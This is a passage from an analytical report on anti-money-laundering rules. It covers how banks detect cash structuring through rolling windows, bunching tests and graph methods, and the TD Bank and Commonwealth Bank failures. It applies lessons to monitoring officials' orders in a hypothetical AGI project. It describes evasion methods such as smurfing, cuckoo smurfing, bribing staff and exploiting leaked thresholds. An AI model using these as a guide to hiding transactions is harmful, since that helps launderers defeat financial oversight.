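A bigger weakness is the model's assumption that a report communicates only that something is suspicious. A SAR contains a narrative, so a good reader can rank the reports. When a review team goes through new SARs looking for leads, every weak report takes time away from a strong one, much as Takáts describes. But even a million irrelevant reports do little harm when an agent is searching for a name he or she already has. Most IRS cases that involve SARs use them in this second way, since only 11.7 percent of all IRS investigations began with one.

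An approving body for AGI would be in the review team's position, so excess reports would hurt it more than they hurt the average investigator.

### Telling banks that they may file less

In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators tried to reduce defensive filing by clarifying when banks must file SARs. Transactions near $10,000 don't by themselves require one. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding a report. Before this, many institutions filed SARs on cash patterns around the threshold without such evidence, according to a law firm's analysis that PYMNTS cites.

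The guidance also says that a bank does not have to separately review a customer after filing a SAR. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing activity every 90 days, and over the years this came to be expected. A bank also does not have to document a decision *not* to file. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* recounts that FinCEN had encouraged such documentation without requiring it, and that a Treasury official acknowledged complaints about an "increasingly onerous level of documentation".

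The change on documentation may matter more than it seems, because a nervous analyst may as well file a report if explaining a decision not to file takes almost as long. In the numerical example, suppose that writing up a decision not to report costs the bank $60. A report then costs only $40 more than not reporting, and the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything drops from $410,000 to $164,000. Removing the paperwork has much the same effect as Takáts's reporting fee, without charging anyone.

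But a bank that keeps no record of its reasons will find it harder to defend itself if the customer turns out to be a launderer, and examiners will find it harder to tell a careful decision from a lazy one. The guidance did not change the law or the penalties, and FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025. A cautious bank could reasonably keep recording its reasons and leave its other practices unchanged.

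An AGI project shouldn't copy this part of the guidance. Software can easily record why it didn't flag a set of orders, and later reviewers would need that record to find patterns the project missed.

### The proposed rule on compliance programs

FinCEN is also trying to change what examiners look for. Every bank must have a compliance program with internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training and independent testing. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule to "fundamentally reform" the requirements for these programs. It had asked for comments on similar ideas in 2020 and proposed an earlier version in 2024.

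Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) explains that FinCEN's proposal considers a program's design separately from its operation. The aim is for examiners to judge whether a program works, not only whether the bank has followed every technical requirement. Banks would focus more on higher-risk customers and activities, and FinCEN would have a larger role in supervision and enforcement.

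Three bank regulators issued a matching proposal in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. The Federal Reserve's version would focus on "significant or systemic" failures and give less weight to "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones, according to Morrison Foerster. In Takáts's model, this would lower the expected penalty for missing a single report, which is close to his first recommendation.

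FinCEN argues that the rule would reduce unnecessary burden and let institutions move resources to higher risks. Banks have long made a related complaint, and many who commented on the 2020 version said that they couldn't set priorities while examiners' expectations were unclear or inconsistent. A bank that fears criticism over any missed pattern will spend as much time on the furniture shop as on a network of shell companies.

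Critics of the reform worry that it will make supervision weaker instead of smarter, a debate that Haque (2026) describes in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*. Each missed case of structuring looks isolated when an examiner finds it, so examiners may need to find many before they recognize a systemic failure. Launderers could also learn which customers a bank considers low-risk and try to resemble them.

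The rule still appears to be only a proposal. FinCEN took comments on it until June 9, 2026. Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, reported in November that FinCEN had deferred a larger rulemaking, which may be this one. If FinCEN adopts the rule as proposed, it will take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues the final version, according to K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule* (2026).

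Being lenient about isolated failures to report would be riskier in an AGI project than at a bank, where the next examination may still reveal a pattern. A charter could be lenient toward staff who misjudged minor orders in good faith, and penalize only failures to report the few kinds of use that could do irreversible harm.

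## How banks detect splitting in transaction data

An analyst's work on a customer often begins with an alert from the bank's software. In the basic test for splitting, the software adds up a customer's cash deposits that are each too small to require a CTR, and flags the customer if the total passes a set amount within a set number of days.

The bank chooses both the dollar total and the time window that its filter uses. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the federal examiners' manual, gives the example of $3,000 transactions that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. The window can roll so that it always covers the latest 15 days, whereas the legal aggregation rule restarts each business day. The manual also describes a bank whose filter responds only to daily cash above $10,000. Such a filter may miss structurers, who often stay slightly below that amount.

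### What a longer window catches

Suppose a bank flags anyone whose smaller cash deposits total more than $30,000 within the window. The table shows the most that each of four customers deposits in any one window of a given length.

| Customer's deposits | 15 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 on each of five days in a row | $45,000 (flagged) | $45,000 (flagged) | $45,000 (flagged) |
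| $9,000 once a week | $27,000 | $45,000 (flagged) | $117,000 (flagged) |
| $9,000 every 30 days | $9,000 | $9,000 | $27,000 |
| A café's takings, $2,500 once a week | $7,500 | $12,500 | $32,500 (flagged) |

Lengthening the window catches the person who splits deposits weekly. But by the time the window reaches 90 days, the rule also flags the café, and it still misses the person who deposits $9,000 a month.

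If the bank lengthens the window but keeps the limit at $30,000, the amount a customer can deposit in a year without an alert falls from about $730,000 with a 15-day window to about $122,000 with a 90-day one. Many honest shops take in at least $122,000 a year in cash. If the bank raises the limit in proportion, to $180,000 over 90 days, it avoids flagging the café but misses all three splitters.

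Banks can therefore run several rules side by side. One filter in the manual covers only cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, so it doesn't flag the café, but a splitter who knows about it can avoid it by depositing $6,500 at a time. Another filter adds up transactions by tax number, so a customer can't hide the total by using several accounts.

A bank can also compare customers with their own past. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that compares each customer's last 7 days with their last 180. This kind of comparison flags a shop owner who suddenly changes habits, but not a café that has always deposited $2,500 a week. But a customer's history can mislead. A check-cashing shop needs to withdraw cash to pay its customers, so FFIEC treats large deposits by such a shop as unusual, however long it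 has been making them.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are splitting cash. Its software catches 90 percent of the splitters and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. It produces 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8 percent of the alerts are right. Most are false because honest customers outnumber splitters 999 to 1.

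Catching every splitter would hardly help, since only 1,000 of 10,990 alerts, or 9 percent, would be correct. Reducing the share of non-splitters wrongly flagged from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would help much more, raising the share of correct alerts to 47 percent. The result also depends on how many splitters there are, which the bank doesn't know. If there were only 100, less than 1 percent of the same software's alerts would be correct.

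Real systems can do worse than the example. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) reports that more than 98 percent of a bank's money-laundering alarms can be false.

A second check can remove most of the false alerts if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates as the first, it would keep 810 of the 900 splitters and only about 100 of the 9,990 honest customers, so almost 90 percent of the remaining alerts would be for actual splitters. But two rules that add up the same deposits tend to make the same mistakes, because a busy café that sets off the 15-day rule will probably set off the 30-day rule too. An analyst who looks at the café's till records uses new evidence, which is one reason banks still pay people to review alerts.

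### The bunching test

A bank can also examine all its transactions together instead of judging customers one by one. If nobody cared about a threshold, the number of transactions would change smoothly as the amounts passed it. Splitting leaves too many transactions just below the threshold and too few just above it. Economists call this bunching, and they have long studied it among taxpayers who report an income just short of a higher tax rate. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, turned it into a test for splitting, which works as follows:

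1. Replace each amount *t* with *z = ln(t) − ln(T)*, where *T* is the threshold. The threshold then sits at zero. If it is $10,000, then $5,000 and $20,000 lie equally far from it, at −0.69 and +0.69. Amounts of money often form a bell curve on this scale, which makes them easier to model.
2. Discard the largest and smallest 0.1 percent of transactions. Sort the rest into bins, with one bin edge exactly at zero, and calculate the share of transactions in each.
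3. Choose a suspect range around the threshold. It should run from the smallest piece a splitter would use to the largest sum a splitter would bother to divide.
4. Fit a polynomial, which is a flexible smooth curve, to the bins *outside* that range. Extend the curve across the range to estimate what the bins would hold if nobody were splitting.
5. Add the excess below the threshold to the shortfall above it.

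The last step gives the test's result, ζ (zeta):

*ζ = Σ below (nᵢ − n̂ᵢ) + Σ above (n̂ᵢ − nᵢ)*

Here *nᵢ* is the share of transactions the bank observes in bin *i*, and *n̂ᵢ* is the share the curve predicts. The first sum covers the suspect bins below the threshold, and the second covers those above it.

For example, a bank might have 100,000 cash deposits and a suspect range of one bin on each side of $10,000.

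| Bin | Curve predicts | Bank observes | Contribution to ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 to $10,000 | 8.0% | 8.9% | 0.9 points |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.5 points |

ζ is therefore 1.4 percentage points. It looks as if customers have turned 500 large deposits into 900 smaller ones.

Chance could produce a small positive result, so the bank repeats the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of its data. If at least 95 percent of the results are above zero, the bank treats this as evidence of splitting.

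The test does not identify who is responsible. In the example, the lower bin holds 8,900 deposits, about 900 of them surplus, and the calculation cannot distinguish those from the other 8,000. A bank that investigated every deposit in the bin would find splitting in about one in ten.

The method also assumes that splitters make deposits close to the threshold and that nobody splits the very largest sums. A dealer who makes $3,000 deposits would fall outside the suspect range in the example and would slightly distort the curve. Customers' preference for round numbers could also cause errors, since a smooth curve doesn't account for a cluster of deposits at exactly $10,000.

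### What the test found in Denmark

Jensen and colleagues first tried the test on simulated data modeled on the records of Spar Nord, a Danish bank. They replaced a small share of the transactions with several smaller ones below the threshold. They then ran the test with suspect ranges that extended different distances above the threshold, two for the smaller dataset and three for the larger.

| Share of transactions split | 50,000 transactions | 250,000 transactions |
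|---|---|---|
| None | No false alarm | No false alarm |
| 0.1% | Missed in both versions | Found in two of three versions |
| 0.5% | Found in both versions | Found in all three versions |

The test missed the 0.1 percent case in the smaller dataset because only 49 transactions were split, into 106. The test's need for large numbers could be a problem for an AGI project with only a few thousand serious orders to examine. Each entry in the table also comes from a single simulated dataset, so the simulations don't show how often the test would raise a false alarm.

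The researchers then applied the test to two kinds of real transactions from 2019, about 50,000 of one and 250,000 of the other. Spar Nord, which has about 440,000 clients, monitored both kinds using secret thresholds. The researchers found no evidence of splitting in either set.

This result is more convincing for the larger set than for the smaller one. In the smaller set, ζ ranged from about −1 to −3 percentage points, which means the curve fitted the real data rather badly. In the simulations, splitting 0.5 percent of the transactions raised ζ by only about 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the same amount of real splitting could have gone unnoticed in the smaller set. In the larger set, ζ stayed between about −0.5 and 0.1 points, which left less room for splitting to go unnoticed.

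The bank later stopped using the threshold for the smaller set. If customers had been staying below the threshold, the pattern of amounts should have changed once it was gone. To check, the researchers compared the last month under the threshold with the same period a year later. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a p-value of 0.26. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

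The check could have detected only fairly widespread splitting. If each month contained about a twelfth of the 50,000 yearly transactions, the gap would have needed to be at least about 3 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Splitting 0.5 percent of transactions would raise the share of transactions below the threshold by only about half a point. Comparisons that used more than two months of data found a difference, but those months overlapped with a Covid-19 lockdown, which the researchers consider the more likely cause.

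### Secret and public thresholds

Jensen and colleagues built the test to find out whether secret thresholds had leaked. The $10,000 reporting threshold is public, but banks generally also set confidential alert thresholds below it. A customer who doesn't know an alert threshold can't deliberately keep transactions just under it, so bunching there suggests that someone has leaked it.

The ban on telling customers about suspicious activity reports helps keep alert thresholds secret. Someone who deposits $4,000, then $5,000, then $6,000 to find the limit normally hears nothing when a deposit triggers an alert. The bank may later ask questions or close the account, but by then the customer can't easily tell which deposit triggered it.

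However, a secret threshold can fail all at once if it leaks, perhaps through a bribed employee. Splitters can then stay below it while the bank still relies on it. FFIEC tells banks to limit access to their monitoring systems and to require senior approval for most changes. It also expects them to document their thresholds, test them regularly and have someone independent validate the system. These checks help a bank notice a badly chosen threshold, but each one adds people who could reveal it.

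Public thresholds have other advantages. Tellers and customers know what the rule requires, and lawmakers can argue about whether the number is sensible. A public threshold also makes it possible to punish evasion, since prosecutors must prove the customer knew about the reporting rule.

American banks therefore use both kinds of threshold. The public threshold determines when they must file a CTR, and the secret ones help them notice people who stay below it. A bank can also change its secret thresholds from time to time, which makes a leak less useful and gives the bank new before-and-after comparisons.

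### Following money through several people's accounts

A rule that adds up one customer's deposits doesn't work against smurfing. If five helpers each deposit $9,000 and transfer it to the same company, none of them looks unusual. The bank can find the connection by mapping accounts as points and transfers as lines, then looking for money that spreads from one account through several others and gathers again in one place, a pattern called scatter-gather.

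*Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (2025) describes a method that marks all the money leaving one account and follows it as recipients pass it on. The bank then looks for accounts that receive a large share of the marked money. In the paper's example, a cutoff of 40 percent identifies three suspect accounts, which received 40, 60 and 70 percent.

Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML against Smurfing*, look at the shape of the network instead. Their method scores each account by examining the accounts it deals with and the accounts *those* deal with. In a pure smurfing scheme, the helpers all have links to the same destination but none to one another. The basic score is

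*score = B − W*,

where *B* is the share of possible links that exist between the helpers and the accounts beyond them. *W* is the share that exist within each of these two groups, where a smurfing scheme should have none.

Suppose account A pays B, C and D, and all three pay E. All three possible links to E exist, and none of the three possible links among B, C and D does, so A scores 1 − 0 = 1. If B and C also paid each other, A's score would fall to about 0.67. An ordinary account in the paper's worked example scores −0.06.

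The score is easy to explain to an investigator, but it ignores amounts and dates. An employer whose staff all shop at the same supermarket creates much the same pattern of payments as A.

Deprez and colleagues tested the method on two synthetic datasets from an IBM simulator of bank transfers, one with about 515,000 accounts and the other with about 2 million. They compared the method with FlowScope, an older method that searches for dense flows of money, and with GraphSAGE, a neural network trained on labeled examples. The table shows how many scatter-gather laundering accounts each method placed among its 1,000 most suspicious accounts. They counted an account as laundering if more than 10 percent of its transactions belonged to a scatter-gather scheme.

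| Method | Smaller dataset (about 185 launderers) | Larger dataset (about 310 launderers) |
|---|---|---|
| FlowScope | 1 | 0 |
| The simple score | 1 | 0 |
| A decision tree trained on the scores | 122 | 5 |
| GraphSAGE, with amounts and other account details | 153 | 190 |

The simple score was almost useless on these datasets, and the decision tree did well only on the smaller one. GraphSAGE did best on both, but it was trained on accounts labeled as scatter-gather launderers, and a real bank would have few accounts with that label.

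Results on artificial data can also depend heavily on how researchers insert the launderers. *AutoAudit* (2020) reports nearly 100 percent accuracy at finding smurfing patterns that its researchers injected into two datasets. When Deprez and colleagues ran the same method on their own simulated networks, it ranked accounts worse than chance on average and ran out of memory on the largest networks. They had to convert its output into a score for each account, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

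Newer neural networks make better use of the connections between accounts. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) tests one on the smaller IBM dataset, in which 0.10 percent of about 5 million transfers are illicit. It reports average precision, which is high when a method ranks illicit transfers above innocent ones and would be about 0.1 percent for a random ranking. The network scored 64.85 percent. XGBoost, a standard method that received the same features but didn't pass information along the links between accounts, scored 38.46 percent. A network of similar size without the paper's design changes scored about 34 percent, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement.

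These scores assume the bank can see every transfer, but a real bank sees only those that involve its own customers. In a simulation by Deprez and colleagues, a single bank saw on average 7 percent of the accounts and links around its customers, and their method no longer worked reliably. Pooling the data of the 50 largest simulated banks raised this to 42 percent and restored the method's modest performance. American banks are allowed to share some information about suspected laundering, but they rarely mention doing so in their reports.

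Cash leaves another gap in the transaction data. If a dealer hands banknotes to five helpers in a parking lot, the bank has no record of the split. It sees only five apparently unrelated deposits and the money being combined afterwards.

### Learned models and fixed rules

The person who writes a fixed rule can explain what it detects. A learned model instead uses combinations of features that separated laundering from innocent activity in past cases that people had labeled.

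OCBC provides the best evidence from real customers. Its fixed rules produced 211 alerts a month, and analysts confirmed 61 percent of them, or about 129. The bank's learned model uses 280 features, most calculated over windows of 7 to 180 days. It produced 302 alerts a month, and analysts confirmed 89 percent, or about 269.

The model was designed to detect money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud, not customers who split cash. Zhang and colleagues also measured the live system's success only by the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirmed, which doesn't count the mules it missed. The system scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week and analysts can investigate about 100, so it can achieve a high success rate by flagging only the clearest cases.

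Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, tested detection methods on 1.4 million synthetic transactions, of which 1,697 were laundering. Fixed rules caught 525 of these but raised 151,939 false alerts. A learned model raised 8 false alerts but caught 64 cases, less than 4 percent.

Most of that difference comes from how strictly the researchers set the model's alert threshold. When they let it flag its top 5 percent of transactions, about 71,000, it caught 34 percent of the laundering. The fixed rules caught 31 percent with more than twice as many alerts. The model was better, but by much less than the comparison between 8 and 151,939 suggests. The fixed rules were also crude. They flagged very large amounts and cross-border transactions and had no rolling window, so the test is weak evidence of how well the best fixed rules would detect splitting.

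The learned model itself relied partly on rolling totals. When Nahimana and Gaba removed those and other measures of customer behavior, the model's average precision fell by a third.

*Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) raises legal objections to using machine-learning models to flag suspicious transactions. A fixed rule flags transactions that match a known sign of laundering, whereas a learned model flags those that resemble patterns in the data, often without any stable definition of what counts as suspicious. The same deposits may receive a different score after the bank retrains the model, and customers can't easily foresee or challenge this. The model may also treat a nationality or a neighborhood as a sign of guilt because of biases in old cases.

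Part of this objection also applies to fixed rules. Banks keep their own thresholds secret from customers, and the ban on disclosing reports protects both kinds of system from challenge. Jensen and Iosifidis point out that the word "suspicious" is deliberately vague in international standards, so human analysts have never worked from a stable definition. But an examiner can read a fixed rule and judge whether it is fair, and doing that is much harder for a model that combines 280 features.

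Banks try to explain individual alerts to their analysts. At OCBC, software identifies the ten features that contributed most to a customer's score, and a language model turns them into a short text. From this, the analyst can learn that a sudden increase in transfers caused the alert, but not whether the customer had a good reason for the increase.

Explanations of graph models are less reliable so far. Shahbazi and colleagues compared the transfers that an explanation tool highlighted with the laundering schemes built into the data. The overlap (transfers in both sets divided by transfers in either) averaged 21 percent, compared with 1 percent for simpler methods. An analyst who relied on the tool would still often have looked at the wrong transfers.

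## How launderers and banks got round the rules

The aggregation rule adds up cash for one person, at one institution, in one business day. Launderers can get round each of those limits. They can also exploit the rule's assumptions that the money moves as cash, that the bank can tell whose it is, and that the bank's staff want to know. The table gives an example of each. Three of the examples come from TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, which pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*.

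| What the rule relies on | How people got round it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Having smurfs or money mules handle part of the money | Waldemar Ratzlaf gave three other people cash to buy checks |
| One institution | Using several banks | A man buying a house made 14 cash transactions at 14 banks |
| One business day | Taking longer | Dennis Hastert made at least 106 small withdrawals in about two and a half years |
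| Cash | Using another channel | A network wired money into TD accounts and withdrew it in Colombia |
| A known owner | Using companies or accounts in other people's names | A supposed jewelry business used at least five shell companies at TD |
| Honest staff | Paying employees | One launderer gave TD employees more than $57,000 in gift cards |

The crime of structuring covers the first three methods, but the other three can work without any splitting.

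The Colombian network collected money at various banks, wired it to about 30 TD checking accounts and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia, where TD had no presence, so no American teller handled that cash. TD's policy allowed 15 debit cards per business account, but the network got as many as 46 for one account. Five TD employees opened accounts for this and similar schemes, often in return for bribes. Launderers made 194,940 withdrawals from those accounts, totaling just over $39 million, or about $200 each.

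Some launderers use people who don't know they are helping. Australian police investigated two groups suspected of "cuckoo smurfing", in which a launderer pays criminal cash into the account of someone expecting a legitimate payment from abroad. Associates overseas keep the original payment. Anyone who adds up the deposits by beneficiary then finds only unrelated, innocent people.

### Who stands behind a company

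A bank can add together the cash of two companies with the same owner only if it knows who the owner is. Since 2018, American banks have had to ask most companies that open an account to name anyone who owns 25 percent or more, plus one person who controls the company. People can stay under this threshold too, by splitting the ownership. If five partners own 20 percent each, the bank learns only the name of the one who runs the business.

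The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, would have required most small companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. Banks could then have compared those reports with what customers told them. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a state still had to report, and even they didn't have to name American owners. Treasury presented this as relief for small businesses, nearly all of which are legitimate. But a launderer who forms five companies in Delaware doesn't have to tell FinCEN who owns or controls them, and each company's bank has to rely largely on what the person opening the account says.

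It is hard to say how much the exemption hindered investigators. A register wouldn't have been much help with the supposed jewelers. TD knew from the day the companies opened their accounts that they were connected, because the same people signed for them. It still filed no suspicious activity report for over 13 months, while the companies moved nearly $120 million. Another TD customer put accounts in the names of front men, who could have lied to a register as easily as to a bank. A register is most useful when the companies use different banks, so that no single bank sees them all.

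An AGI project could have the same difficulty if contractors or AI agents place orders on an official's behalf. Its log would need to record the person each order is for, as well as the account used to place it.

### TD Bank

TD had a qualified compliance officer, written policies and some of the necessary controls. Prosecutors accepted that parts of its program "appeared adequate on paper".

Between January 2018 and April 2024, however, TD's software did not monitor 92 percent of the bank's transactions, which carried $18.3 trillion, or 74 percent of the value. It left out domestic electronic payments, most checks and transfers between TD accounts. In about 2011, TD had also switched off several rules that flagged large cash deposits by businesses. It intended to adjust and restore them, but they stayed off until late 2022. One of these rules would have raised about 161 alerts on the main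 account of the supposed jewelers, who deposited $122 million in cash there, but TD's software raised none.

Cost explains much of this. Banks have to pay analysts to read every alert, and TD expected its departments to keep their budgets flat. It spent less on US money-laundering controls in fiscal year 2021 than in 2018, although profits rose by about 26 percent. Over nearly a decade it added no monitoring rules and removed at least nine. By early 2018 it had mostly stopped testing whether its alert thresholds were too high. It didn't resume the tests after prosecutors penalized another bank that February, partly for stopping the same tests.

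When TD started monitoring a new channel, it used limits that hardly any customer could reach. In August 2020 it put Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, under two rules written for wire transfers. They flagged a personal customer who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD capped a personal customer's Zelle payments at $10,000 in any 30 days. Zelle payments alone could never trigger the first rule, and they could trigger the second only if a customer sent more than 90% of the 30-day maximum in five days. The following July, TD executives told their federal examiners that the bank was monitoring Zelle. An aggregate-action trigger could be just as ineffective if its drafters never checked the limit against what an official can order in the time window.

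Da Ying Sze, a TD customer whom employees knew as David, moved about $474 million through the bank between January 2018 and February 2021 without trying to keep his transactions below $10,000. On one day in July 2020, he handled a $372,000 cash transaction at a Manhattan branch while the account's owner sat in the background, and another for $290,000 at a different branch. TD filed CTRs, but they named the account holders as the people who had brought the cash. Sze was missing from 564 reports covering about $413 million.

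Sze had therefore got round the part of the rule that adds up cash by conductor. An agent who searched FinCEN's database for his name would have found little, even though TD had reported most of the money. His case is a good argument against two banks' proposal to add up cash only by beneficiary, because the beneficiaries were front men and he was the only link between them.

The software made the error easy because it pre-filled the form with the account holder's details. Some employees also had reasons not to correct the form. Wilfredo Aquino, an assistant store manager, processed about 1,680 bank checks worth more than $92 million for the network. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he knew that Sze was depositing the cash and never named him. A judge sentenced Aquino to 46 months in prison, Banking Dive reports.

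Many employees noticed. One asked how buying more than $1 million of bank checks with cash in a day was "not money laundering", and a colleague replied that it was. Branch staff sent warnings to the compliance team, but the team was understaffed and behind on its work. In August 2020 a manager approved a procedure that let the team tell branches to stop reporting a customer they had already reported, unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. Several employees took this to mean the bank was comfortable with the risk.

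Regular reports also identified the network's purchases as extreme. They went to only one executive, who didn't read them carefully because she wrongly assumed that other executives received them too.

Between 2018 and 2021, TD took nearly four months on average to close an account after deciding to close it. Customers moved another $5.16 billion in the meantime, including $168 million through accounts linked to Sze and the Colombian network. If an AGI project finds that an official has been splitting orders, it should be able to suspend the official's access that day.

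TD agreed to pay a criminal fine of $1.43 billion, forfeit $452 million and pay FinCEN $1.3 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). It also accepted five years of probation and two outside monitors, one for three years and one for four. The bank's main federal regulator barred it from opening US branches or growing its US assets without permission, and can make it shrink by 7 percent a year if it doesn't fix its compliance problems satisfactorily (Lowenstein Sandler, 2024). That restriction may worry a bank's executives more than a fine, because it limits the growth that the savings on compliance were meant to support.

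Regulators had already imposed a smaller penalty on TD in 2013, when they fined it $37.5 million for failing to report about $900 million of suspicious activity in time. In 2026 TD spent $561 million repairing its US controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). It expects to spend $350 million to $400 million the following year and to carry out its planned repairs during 2027. It also wants to open 100 American branches by the end of 2028, if regulators allow it.

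Cases against former TD Bank employees continue. In June 2026 a judge sentenced one of them to 24 months in prison for taking bribes and helping to launder more than $5.5 million (IRS, *TD bank insider sentenced to prison for accepting bribes*, 2026). *Former Florida TD Bank employee admits laundering millions for Colombian criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports another guilty plea in October.

Bank of America had failures similar to TD's. That same month, Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against the bank. It admitted willfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act, and it had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion* (2026).

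### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

TD's managers knew about many of the gaps in their monitoring. At Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest, a reporting system failed for almost three years without anyone noticing.

In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced deposit machines that counted cash and credited it at once, so the account holder could immediately send it abroad. People could use the machines anonymously, at any hour, and deposit as much as they liked. The bank's own program required it to assess the laundering risk of any such channel before launch, but it launched the machines without doing so. Five machines took in A$868,825 in the first month, and five years later 805 machines were taking in about A$1.7 billion a month. *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018) includes the facts the bank later agreed with AUSTRAC,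 Australia's counterpart to FinCEN.

Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more. Commonwealth Bank's software found them by searching for two transaction codes. In November 2012, staff added a third code for some cash deposits to remove an error message that customers saw in online banking, but nobody added the code to the reporting software. By September 2015, the bank had failed to report 53,506 deposits on time. These totalled A$624.7 million and made up about 95 percent of the reportable deposits through its deposit machines, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018).

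AUSTRAC uncovered the fault by comparing two kinds of report. In August 2015 the bank sent it a suspicious activity report that mentioned two large cash deposits, and AUSTRAC couldn't find the threshold reports that should have accompanied them. It asked the bank why, and within weeks the bank had found and filed the other missing reports. The bank's own checks had missed 53,506 absent reports, but AUSTRAC needed only two to spot the problem because it had a second source of information. An AGI project could copy this by having two systems record orders independently and letting an outside body compare them. It could also submit batches of split test orders to see whether the trigger responds.

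A separate error disrupted monitoring of smaller deposits. When staff merged data from two systems in 2012, the field showing whether an account was personal or commercial stayed blank for 778,370 accounts. Many monitoring rules depended on that field, so for up to three years they didn't work properly on those accounts.

Some customers kept their deposits below A$10,000, and the bank often did notice this. The court found that it had repeatedly failed to report "obvious and very specific patterns of structuring" that its staff had already identified. On 40 occasions analysts didn't report suspicious activity on time, or at all, because they had reported something similar on the same account within the past three months. They had misunderstood the law, which required a new report each time. TD's instruction to its branches had much the same effect. Both banks gave less attention to a pattern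 the longer it continued, although persistence distinguishes a scheme from a few odd deposits. Reviewers of AGI orders could make the same mistake with an official whose requests they had already queried once.

By about July 2015 the bank had evidence that criminal groups were laundering several million dollars through the machines. But a year later it rated the remaining risk as low, partly because its monitoring was producing reports of suspicious activity. It didn't limit deposits until November 2017, after AUSTRAC had sued. The daily limit of A$20,000 covered only deposits into personal accounts made with the bank's own cards, so a depositor could get round it by using several cards or a card from another bank. In April 2018 the bank applied the limit to each account instead and lowered it to A$10,000, with higher limits for some businesses.

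The court approved a penalty of A$700 million, about 7 percent of the bank's profit for the 2017 financial year. Banking Day's *CBA pays $700m to shut down money laundering case* attributes A$125 million of it to the late threshold reports and A$100 million to the unmonitored accounts. The court accepted that the bank had not broken the law deliberately. The bank had also sent AUSTRAC 264 reports about the people and groups in the case.

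Better drafting would not have prevented either failure, because Australia's threshold and the American duty to name the person who brings the cash were both clear. The people responsible for counting at TD had a financial reason not to do it, and those at Commonwealth Bank believed a computer was doing it. An AGI charter would therefore have to settle who pays the people who review orders. If the office that places the orders also sets the reviewers' budget, it can weaken the trigger without changing its wording.

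### Less laundering, or laundering somewhere else

Sze tried many financial institutions and put most of his money through TD, which he said had by far the most permissive procedures. In September 2019, TD's compliance managers acknowledged among themselves that other banks had tightened their controls on withdrawals in Colombia and that the launderers were coming to TD as a result. Withdrawals there from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

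This is fairly direct evidence that controls move laundering from one bank to another, although TD also charged lower fees than its peers for withdrawals abroad, which would have attracted the same customers. It also shows that controls can work, since the stricter banks did get rid of the launderers. Nobody knows how much of the money the launderers would have moved by another route if TD had been equally strict.

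In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized less than 1 percent of it, probably about 0.2 percent. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that anti-money-laundering rules had less than a 0.1 percent impact on criminal finances and that compliance cost more than a hundred times what authorities recovered.

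Defenders of the rules reply that seizures are the wrong measure. Suppose the rules raise a launderer's fee from 2 percent to 10 percent. A trafficker with $1 million to launder pays another $80,000, and some smaller criminals may decide that the business isn't worth it, even though the police have seized nothing. Seizure figures also leave out people who went to prison because of a report and those who never tried to launder money because they expected to be caught.

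The reply is sound but limited. The sceptics' percentages are weaker than they look because the total amount of laundered money is a guess, but it is also easy to claim deterrence that doesn't show up in the figures. The best test would be whether laundering has become more expensive. Prices in a secret market are hard to collect, but the TD case provides some. Sze's gift cards came to about $1 for every $8,300 he moved through the bank, and the employees who helped the Colombian networks took between $50 and $2,500 per account. Those sums are only part of the cost of laundering, but they suggest that one lax bank can keep the price low for every launderer who finds it.

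Commonwealth Bank agreed in its settlement that introducing deposit limits earlier would have disrupted laundering by drug syndicates. This is plausible, but it is an admission in a lawsuit rather than a measurement, and the syndicates might have taken their cash elsewhere. The rules probably make laundering harder at banks that apply them well, but nobody has shown that they greatly reduce the total amount laundered.

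Displacement could be less of a problem for AGI approvals, because an official in a centralized project may have only one system to ask, while a launderer turned away by one bank can try thousands of others. That advantage would disappear if an agency or contractor kept a copy of the model and the orders given to that copy never reached the common log.

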